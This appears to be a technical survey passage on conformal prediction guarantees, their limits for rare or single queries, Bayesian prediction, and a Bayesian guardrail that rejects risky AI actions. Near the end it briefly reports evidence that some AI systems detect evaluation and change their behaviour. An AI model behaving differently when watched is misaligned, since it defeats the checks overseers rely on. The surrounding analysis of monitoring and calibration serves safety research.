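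If the system learns the correct answer after each query, it can respond by adjusting its prediction sets. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, does this by changing the miscoverage level it uses. Let αₜ be the level for query t, and let errₜ be 1 if the set misses and 0 if it covers. The next level is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

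where γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the level and so tends to enlarge the next set, while a covered answer raises it slightly.

The level cannot drift far. If it falls below 0, the method returns all possible answers, which cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the method returns the empty set, which must miss, so the level falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the changes over T queries shows that the share of misses differs from α by at most

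(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

This bound holds for every sequence of queries and answers, even if an opponent chooses each one after seeing all the earlier sets. But it can take many queries to become useful. With α₁ = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 queries and 1.8 points after 10,000.

In a test on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, a version with a fixed level clearly failed for four of them in some periods, including the 2008 financial crisis for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The adaptive version's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from random misses at a 10% rate.

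With a larger γ, the method reacts faster to changes, but the sets are less stable. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), presents a method that adapts to the size of the changes and gives bounds for shorter periods.

Tight control of the long-run miss rate also has a drawback when the data distribution has not changed. If the data are independent and an ideal method misses each answer with probability 10%, its number of misses over 10,000 queries has a standard deviation of 30. A method that must always keep its number of misses within a small fixed distance of 10% of the queries therefore has to depart from the ideal method repeatedly.

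*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies methods that must keep the share of misses within a constant times T^(−β) of α on every sequence. On independent data, the number of queries where such a method's result differs from the ideal method's can grow at least as fast as √T if β ≤ 1/2, and as fast as T^β if β is larger. Split conformal prediction does not control the long-run rate on every sequence, but it already differs from the ideal method on a number of queries of order √T. Gui and colleagues enforce limits with β ≤ 1/2 without increasing this rate of growth by running split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the misses would otherwise break the limit. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has β = 1, and its coverage keeps fluctuating however long it runs.

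### When every error falls on one kind of query

The long-run guarantee counts misses but ignores where they fall. A simple sequence shows how uneven they can be. Gui and colleagues analyse a version of adaptive conformal inference that changes the score threshold directly. With a step size of 1 day and α = 0.1, it raises the threshold by 0.9 days after a miss and lowers it by 0.1 days after a covered answer. Suppose every tenth patient is hard, with an error of 3 days, and all the others are easy, with errors of 0.5 days:

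| Patient | Kind | Error (days) | Threshold (days) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | 0.5 | 2.0 | covered |
| 2 | Easy | 0.5 | 1.9 | covered |
| … | Easy | 0.5 | falls by 0.1 each time | covered |
| 9 | Easy | 0.5 | 1.2 | covered |
| 10 | Hard | 3.0 | 1.1 | missed |
| 11 | Easy | 0.5 | 2.0 | covered |

The threshold is back at 2.0 days for patient 11, and the pattern repeats. After 1,000 patients, the method has covered every easy patient and missed all 100 hard ones, which is exactly the number of misses the target allows.

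In *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) extend the method to groups. Each threshold is the sum of the coefficients for the query's groups, as in the regression of Jung and colleagues, and the method updates only those coefficients after the query. In the example, suppose easy and hard patients have separate coefficients that both start at 2.0 days. The hard patients' threshold rises to 2.9 days after one miss and to 3.8 after another. It then covers nine hard patients, misses the next, and repeats this cycle, so their coverage approaches 90%.

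The guarantee is weak for small groups. For two overlapping groups, scores between 0 and 1, a step size of 1 and a 90% target, Ramalingam and colleagues' argument limits the error in a group's coverage to

√(3.42T)/(number of queries from the group).

After 100,000 queries, the proof allows coverage to differ from the target by up to 6 percentage points for a group with 10,000 queries and up to 58 points for one with 1,000. In experiments, the coefficients grew much more slowly than the proof allows, so actual coverage was closer to the target. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes an earlier method that also aims for the target coverage among queries with the same threshold.

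Ramalingam and colleagues also show that a low average pinball loss does not imply good coverage. Suppose the true scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and a method's thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. With a 50% target, the method's average loss is 0.05, compared with at least 0.125 for any fixed threshold, but none of its sets contain the true outcome because each threshold is 0.1 below the true score.

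Online methods need the correct answer to each query before they can adjust, and getting these answers is expensive if an expert has to check every response from a language model. Like the other group methods, the multi-group version guarantees coverage only for groups that the developer has named.

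## What the guarantees say about a single answer

Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI predictor how seriously two drugs interact. The possible answers are "none", "mild", "moderate" and "severe". The developer calibrated the predictor on 1,000 labelled queries with α = 0.1, and for this pair of drugs it returns the set {none}. What the pharmacist can conclude depends on the kind of guarantee:

| Guarantee | What it allows the pharmacist to conclude |
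|---|---|
| Marginal | At least 90% of queries from the same source get a set with the correct level, averaged over calibration sets. |
| Training-conditional | With 95% confidence in the calibration set, at least 86.1% of future queries do. |
| Group-conditional, for children | At least 90% of queries about children do. |
| Label-conditional | At most 10% of severe interactions get a set that omits "severe". |
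| Long-run, for online methods | Over a long sequence of queries, about 90% of sets contain the correct level. |
| Conditional, under an assumption | If the assumption is true, a query about exactly this pair gets such a set with probability at least 90%. |

Only the last row is about this pair of drugs. The others average over many queries and differ in which queries they include.

If the pharmacist knows how common severe interactions are, the label-conditional guarantee can also help bound how often a set that omits "severe" is wrong. Suppose severe interactions make up 1% of queries, and 80% of all sets omit "severe". Sets that wrongly omit it then make up at most 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%, of queries. Among the sets that omit "severe", at most 0.1%/80%, or one in 800, are wrong to do so. This bound applies to the average over all such sets, and the rate for unusual drugs could be much higher.

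### From an average to one query

A marginal guarantee limits the share of queries that can have poor coverage. If a share s of queries each have at least a probability t of a miss, they contribute at least st to the average miss probability. That average is at most α, so s is at most α/t. With α = 0.1, up to half of queries could have a 20% chance of a miss, or up to a fifth could have a 50% chance, or up to a tenth could have sets that always miss.

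These limits hold on average over calibration sets. For a single set of 1,000 examples, Vovk's bound raises the limit on the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.139 at 95% confidence, so up to 28% of queries could each have a 50% chance of a miss.

Similarly, if a particular type of query makes up a share p of queries, its miscoverage is at most α/p, by the same reasoning as Lemma 1 of Barber and colleagues. The table applies this bound to different types. Its last column gives the smallest number of calibration examples for which the threshold is finite at the required α.

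| Share of queries | Highest possible miscoverage at α = 0.1 | α that guarantees 90% coverage for the type | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% | 0.05 | 19 |
| 1 in 5 | 50% | 0.02 | 49 |
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 0.01 | 99 |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 0.001 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.0001 | 9,999 |

At α = 0.1, the marginal guarantee puts no limit on the failure rate for any type that makes up 10% of queries or less. Using it to limit failures to 10% for a type that makes up one query in 1,000 requires α = 0.0001, which needs at least 9,999 calibration examples. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest of their scores, so every user gets a prediction set loose enough to cover the worst example.

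If the developer can name the type beforehand, nine examples of it are enough to set a separate threshold. A random sample would need about 9,000 queries to include nine, so naming the type saves little labelling unless the developer can search for examples directly. Those examples must also resemble future queries of that type. The main advantage of a separate threshold is that other users keep their smaller prediction sets.

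Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help an individual user either. A pharmacist at a transplant clinic may ask only about unusual combinations of drugs. If these make up 1% of all queries, the predictor could miss on all of them and still have 90% coverage overall.

### Small sets and correct answers

The set {none} has a single member, so it is tempting to read the guarantee as a 90% probability that "none" is correct. But coverage can differ greatly between small and large sets. Suppose the predictor handles 1,000 queries as follows:

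| Levels in the set | Queries | Sets with the correct level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 222 | 74% |
| 2 | 300 | 282 | 94% |
| 3 | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A set with all four levels always contains the correct one. These sets raise the average coverage, so smaller sets can miss more often without bringing the average below the guarantee. Here, sets with one level are wrong 26% of the time.

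The α/p limit also applies to these sets, because it holds for any subset of queries, even one defined by the predictor's output. The predictor gives single-level sets for 30% of queries, so up to a third of those sets could be wrong. To guarantee that at least 90% of them are right, the developer would need α = 0.03, assuming 30% of queries still got a single-level set at that α. In practice, fewer probably would, so α would have to be even lower.

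When a prediction set has more than one member, the coverage guarantee does not divide the probability between them. If the set is {moderate, severe}, the pharmacist can't infer that either level has a 45% chance of being correct, or that moderate is more likely than severe. The model may supply such probabilities, but the guarantee does not apply to them.

In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2024) describes a medical journal commentary that recommended conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". She thinks people confuse using information about a patient to construct the prediction set with guaranteeing coverage for that patient. A reader asked whether one could at least say that a particular case "cannot be classified" at the chosen level of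 confidence. Jessica thought so, as long as nobody took this to mean that the true probability for that case was known.

If two drugs do interact severely, the prediction set {none} is wrong, and any remaining probability reflects only what the pharmacist knows. The 90% guarantee describes the procedure that produced the set.

### A probability for this query

Bayesian prediction offers what the pharmacist actually wants, a probability for this pair of drugs. It starts with a list of theories about how answers depend on inputs and gives each theory a prior probability. After seeing the data D, it computes each theory's posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. The predicted probability of an answer y is then an average over theories:

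P(y, given x and D) = Σ P(τ, given D) × P(y, given x and τ), summing over all theories τ.

Suppose two theories about the drug pair give different chances of a severe interaction, 2% under theory A and 60% under theory B. If their posterior probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 7.8%. The pharmacist can weigh this number against the drugs' benefits and update it when new information arrives. If the theories and priors are right, the number also remains correct for rare drugs and for queries someone selected after seeing the prediction.

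A Bayesian prediction interval can have lower coverage than stated if its prior is wrong. Suppose a new treatment changes patients' stays by θ days on average, and individual changes vary around θ with a standard deviation of 1 day. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 day. If the first patient's stay changes by 2 days, the 90% interval for the next patient's change is 1 ± 2.01 days. Over many treatments whose effects follow the prior, intervals computed this way contain the next patient's change 90% of the time. If the true effects instead have a standard deviation of 3 days, the intervals contain it only 72% of the time.

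More data would largely correct this. With ten patients per treatment instead of one, coverage under the wrong prior is 89%. But rare queries have little relevant data, so a Bayesian answer to one depends most on the prior, which is the part of the model that is hardest to check.

### Why a conformal set is not a belief

Conformal sets need no prior, but they don't behave like probabilities. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, prove that split conformal sets can change when the mix of inputs changes, even if the distribution of answers at each input stays the same. In the hospital example, when hard cases rose from 10% to 30% of admissions, the new threshold widened the intervals for easy patients too. With enough data, a Bayesian model that described easy and hard patients correctly would give easy patients the same interval before and after the change.

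Users also can't update a conformal guarantee as they would a belief. By the ranking argument, a new score has a 10% chance of falling in each of the ten gaps around nine calibration scores, but only before anyone sees those nine scores. If two of them turn out to be 5.00 and 5.01, and the next one up is 9, few people would still think the new score is as likely to fall between 5.00 and 5.01 as between 5.01 and 9.

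Datta and colleagues draw on older results to show that no ordinary probability distribution for an endless exchangeable sequence of numbers gives every gap the same probability, given the values seen so far, at every sample size. So if the pharmacist learns that the patient has kidney disease, there is no general rule for turning the 90% into a new probability. The pharmacist would need a model, or a guarantee calibrated on patients with kidney disease.

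*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) considers systems with several parts, such as a predictor that performs well on average loss, a monitor that limits false alarms and a conformal set that guarantees coverage. It constructs examples in which one part meets its own standard while another fails. One predictor estimates the probability of an event by its past frequency, so after ten harmless actions it gives harm a probability of zero. A standard Bayesian rule gives 0.5/11, or 4.5%. A valid conformal set can accompany either predictor.

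This is nearly true by definition, because the standards apply to different parts of the system, and Polson and Zantedeschi stress that one system can meet several of them. It is still a useful warning to developers who might cite coverage as evidence that the underlying probabilities are sound.

### Bounding harm one query at a time

Some AI safety proposals need a limit on risk for each query, because a single harmful action could be disastrous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a *guardrail*, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm might be too high. The paper assumes a countable list of theories, each of which gives a probability of harm for every action in every context. It also assumes that the list includes the true theory and that this theory has a positive prior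 probability.

The first bound applies to independent observations. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. If harm means a severe interaction, the products in the two-theory example are 0.018 for A and 0.06 for B, so the guardrail uses B's 60% instead of the 7.8% average.

With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable. The chosen theory then has a posterior probability no higher than the true theory's, but the product of its posterior and harm probabilities is at least as large, so its harm probability must be at least as large too. From then on, the guardrail never underestimates the probability of harm. The theorem does not give the amount of data required.

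The second bound does not require independence. The guardrail takes three steps, using a small constant c:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable, given the data.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior probability is at least c times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Use the highest harm probability that any remaining theory gives.

Suppose c is below δ times the true theory's prior probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is at least as high as the true probability of harm in every context at every time. The proof shows that the true theory probably stays on the list. When the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of its posterior probability does not increase on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the posterior probability stays at or above δ times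 the prior, which is more than c, and step 2 keeps the theory.

Unlike a marginal guarantee, this bound covers rare queries and queries that an attacker has chosen. The assumption about the list makes the bound consistent with the impossibility theorem. The theorem's proof relies on being able to change the answers at any single input, x₀, and with a continuum of possible inputs, a countable list can't include all such changes.

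If the list includes a theory that differs from the truth only by predicting certain harm at x₀, data from other inputs can't distinguish it from the truth. The guardrail must reject actions at x₀ unless that theory's prior probability is extremely small relative to the true theory's. How small depends on c. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million and δ = 0.05, c must be below one in 20 million. A single far-fetched theory just above that level could block a harmless action.

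Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The expected rewards depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 equally likely theories. With c close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. With c close to 1, it rarely intervened, and it usually underestimated the harm of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simple one that averaged over theories. The theorem gives a useful guarantee in this game only when c is below about 0.001.

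The online note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the bound is void if the list omits the true theory, and that nobody can check whether the list contains it without already knowing how the world works in the respects that matter for harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that, if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory overall may still be badly wrong about a rare kind of harm, so the objection seems right for the queries that matter most.

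### What an approximation loses

Computing the exact posterior over all plausible theories is generally infeasible. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a neural network to approximate it. They assume that, for any margin of error, the share of queries on which the network's probability is within that margin of the exact one approaches 100% as training continues. Confident errors, such as giving a query a probability above 95% when the exact value is below 90%, therefore become rare.

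They acknowledge that, after any finite amount of training, the network may still be overconfident on rare queries. The approximation therefore replaces a probability for each query with a guarantee about most queries, so the α/p arithmetic applies again. If the network's error exceeds some margin on 0.1% of queries, those could be all the queries of a type that makes up 0.1% of the total.

A safety margin helps with the other queries. Suppose the guardrail should reject actions with more than a 1% probability of harm, and the network's estimates are usually within 0.4 percentage points of the exact probabilities. The guardrail can then be set to accept an action only if its estimate is below 0.6%. This protects against ordinary errors but not the rare large ones.

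The main safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to cause a specified harm, not the error rate for a particular answer. The bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with similar loss, and the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small, but have not measured either. The theorem excludes mistakes due to limited data or computing power, and it measures harm by the exact posterior instead of what actually happens.

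### The case for conformal prediction as a check

Bayesian predictions can fail without warning when the model or its approximation is wrong, so it makes sense to test them against outcomes. Conformal prediction does this and also corrects the average error. Datta and colleagues recommend using the probability model for updating and decisions, and conformal prediction as a final check that guarantees coverage.

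In the earlier example, a prior three times too narrow reduced coverage from 90% to 72%. If the developer had data on 999 past treatments, each with one patient to predict from and one to check the prediction against, calibration would widen the interval from about ±2.01 to about ±3.08 days and restore 90% coverage for new treatments from the same source. The developer would also learn that the model's nominal 98.8% intervals cover only 90% of outcomes, a clear sign of overconfidence. If the prior had been right, calibration would have barely changed the intervals.

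The check requires neither access to the model's internals nor a theory of why the model fails. However, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Calibration scores from such a system might not be exchangeable with its scores in use.

### The case against relying on it for rare, high-stakes queries

Coverage counts every miss equally. Suppose 10 of the pharmacist's next 1,000 queries involve severe interactions. A predictor that misses only those 10 has 99% coverage, while one that misses only 100 mild interactions has 90%. Most pharmacists would prefer the second predictor, although its coverage is lower.

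Label-conditional calibration addresses this but needs examples of the rare outcome. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%, it needs at least 99 harmful queries. If one query in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 990,000 labelled queries to include that many. An attacker could also choose a kind of harm that was rare among those examples.

No other method does better than conformal prediction without assumptions, which is a good reason to keep it as a check. But a 90% average is still not informative about one dangerous query. For such queries, the developer can collect labelled examples of the same type, justify a model that connects them to more common queries, or have an expert answer them.

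### How to state a guarantee

"This answer is 90% reliable" leaves out nearly everything a user needs to interpret the number. A developer who publishes a guarantee should disclose at least six facts:

| Fact | Example | Why the user needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The set contains the correct level. | This can be far more likely than the top answer being correct. |
| Population | Queries from pharmacists at three hospitals, January to March 2026 | Coverage may be lower for other users or after a change in practice. |
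| Groups | Children and adults, calibrated separately | Coverage of unnamed groups may be much lower. |
| α | 0.1 | A type with share p can have miscoverage of up to α/p. |
| Calibration size | 2,000 queries, including 240 about children | Coverage from one calibration set is usually within about 1.3 points of 90% overall, but only within about 4 points for children. |
| Correctness judge | Two pharmacologists who agree on the level | The guarantee is about the judge's answers, which may be wrong. |

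For the drug predictor, the statement might read:

> For at least 90% of queries like those we collected from three hospitals in early 2026, the set contains the interaction level that two pharmacologists would choose. The 90% is an average over queries and over possible calibration samples. The guarantee also holds separately for children and for adults. We calibrated on 2,000 queries, 240 of them about children. We offer no guarantee for particular drugs, or for sets that contain only one level.

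If the system states a different probability for each prompt, the developer should also explain which prompts the stated probability averages over.

A pharmacist looking at {none} would still want to know how often single-level sets are correct. The developer can estimate this on separate test data. If 444 of 600 such sets are correct, the estimate is 74%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Printing 74% next to the set would be more helpful than printing 90%, though 74% is also an average over many pairs of drugs.
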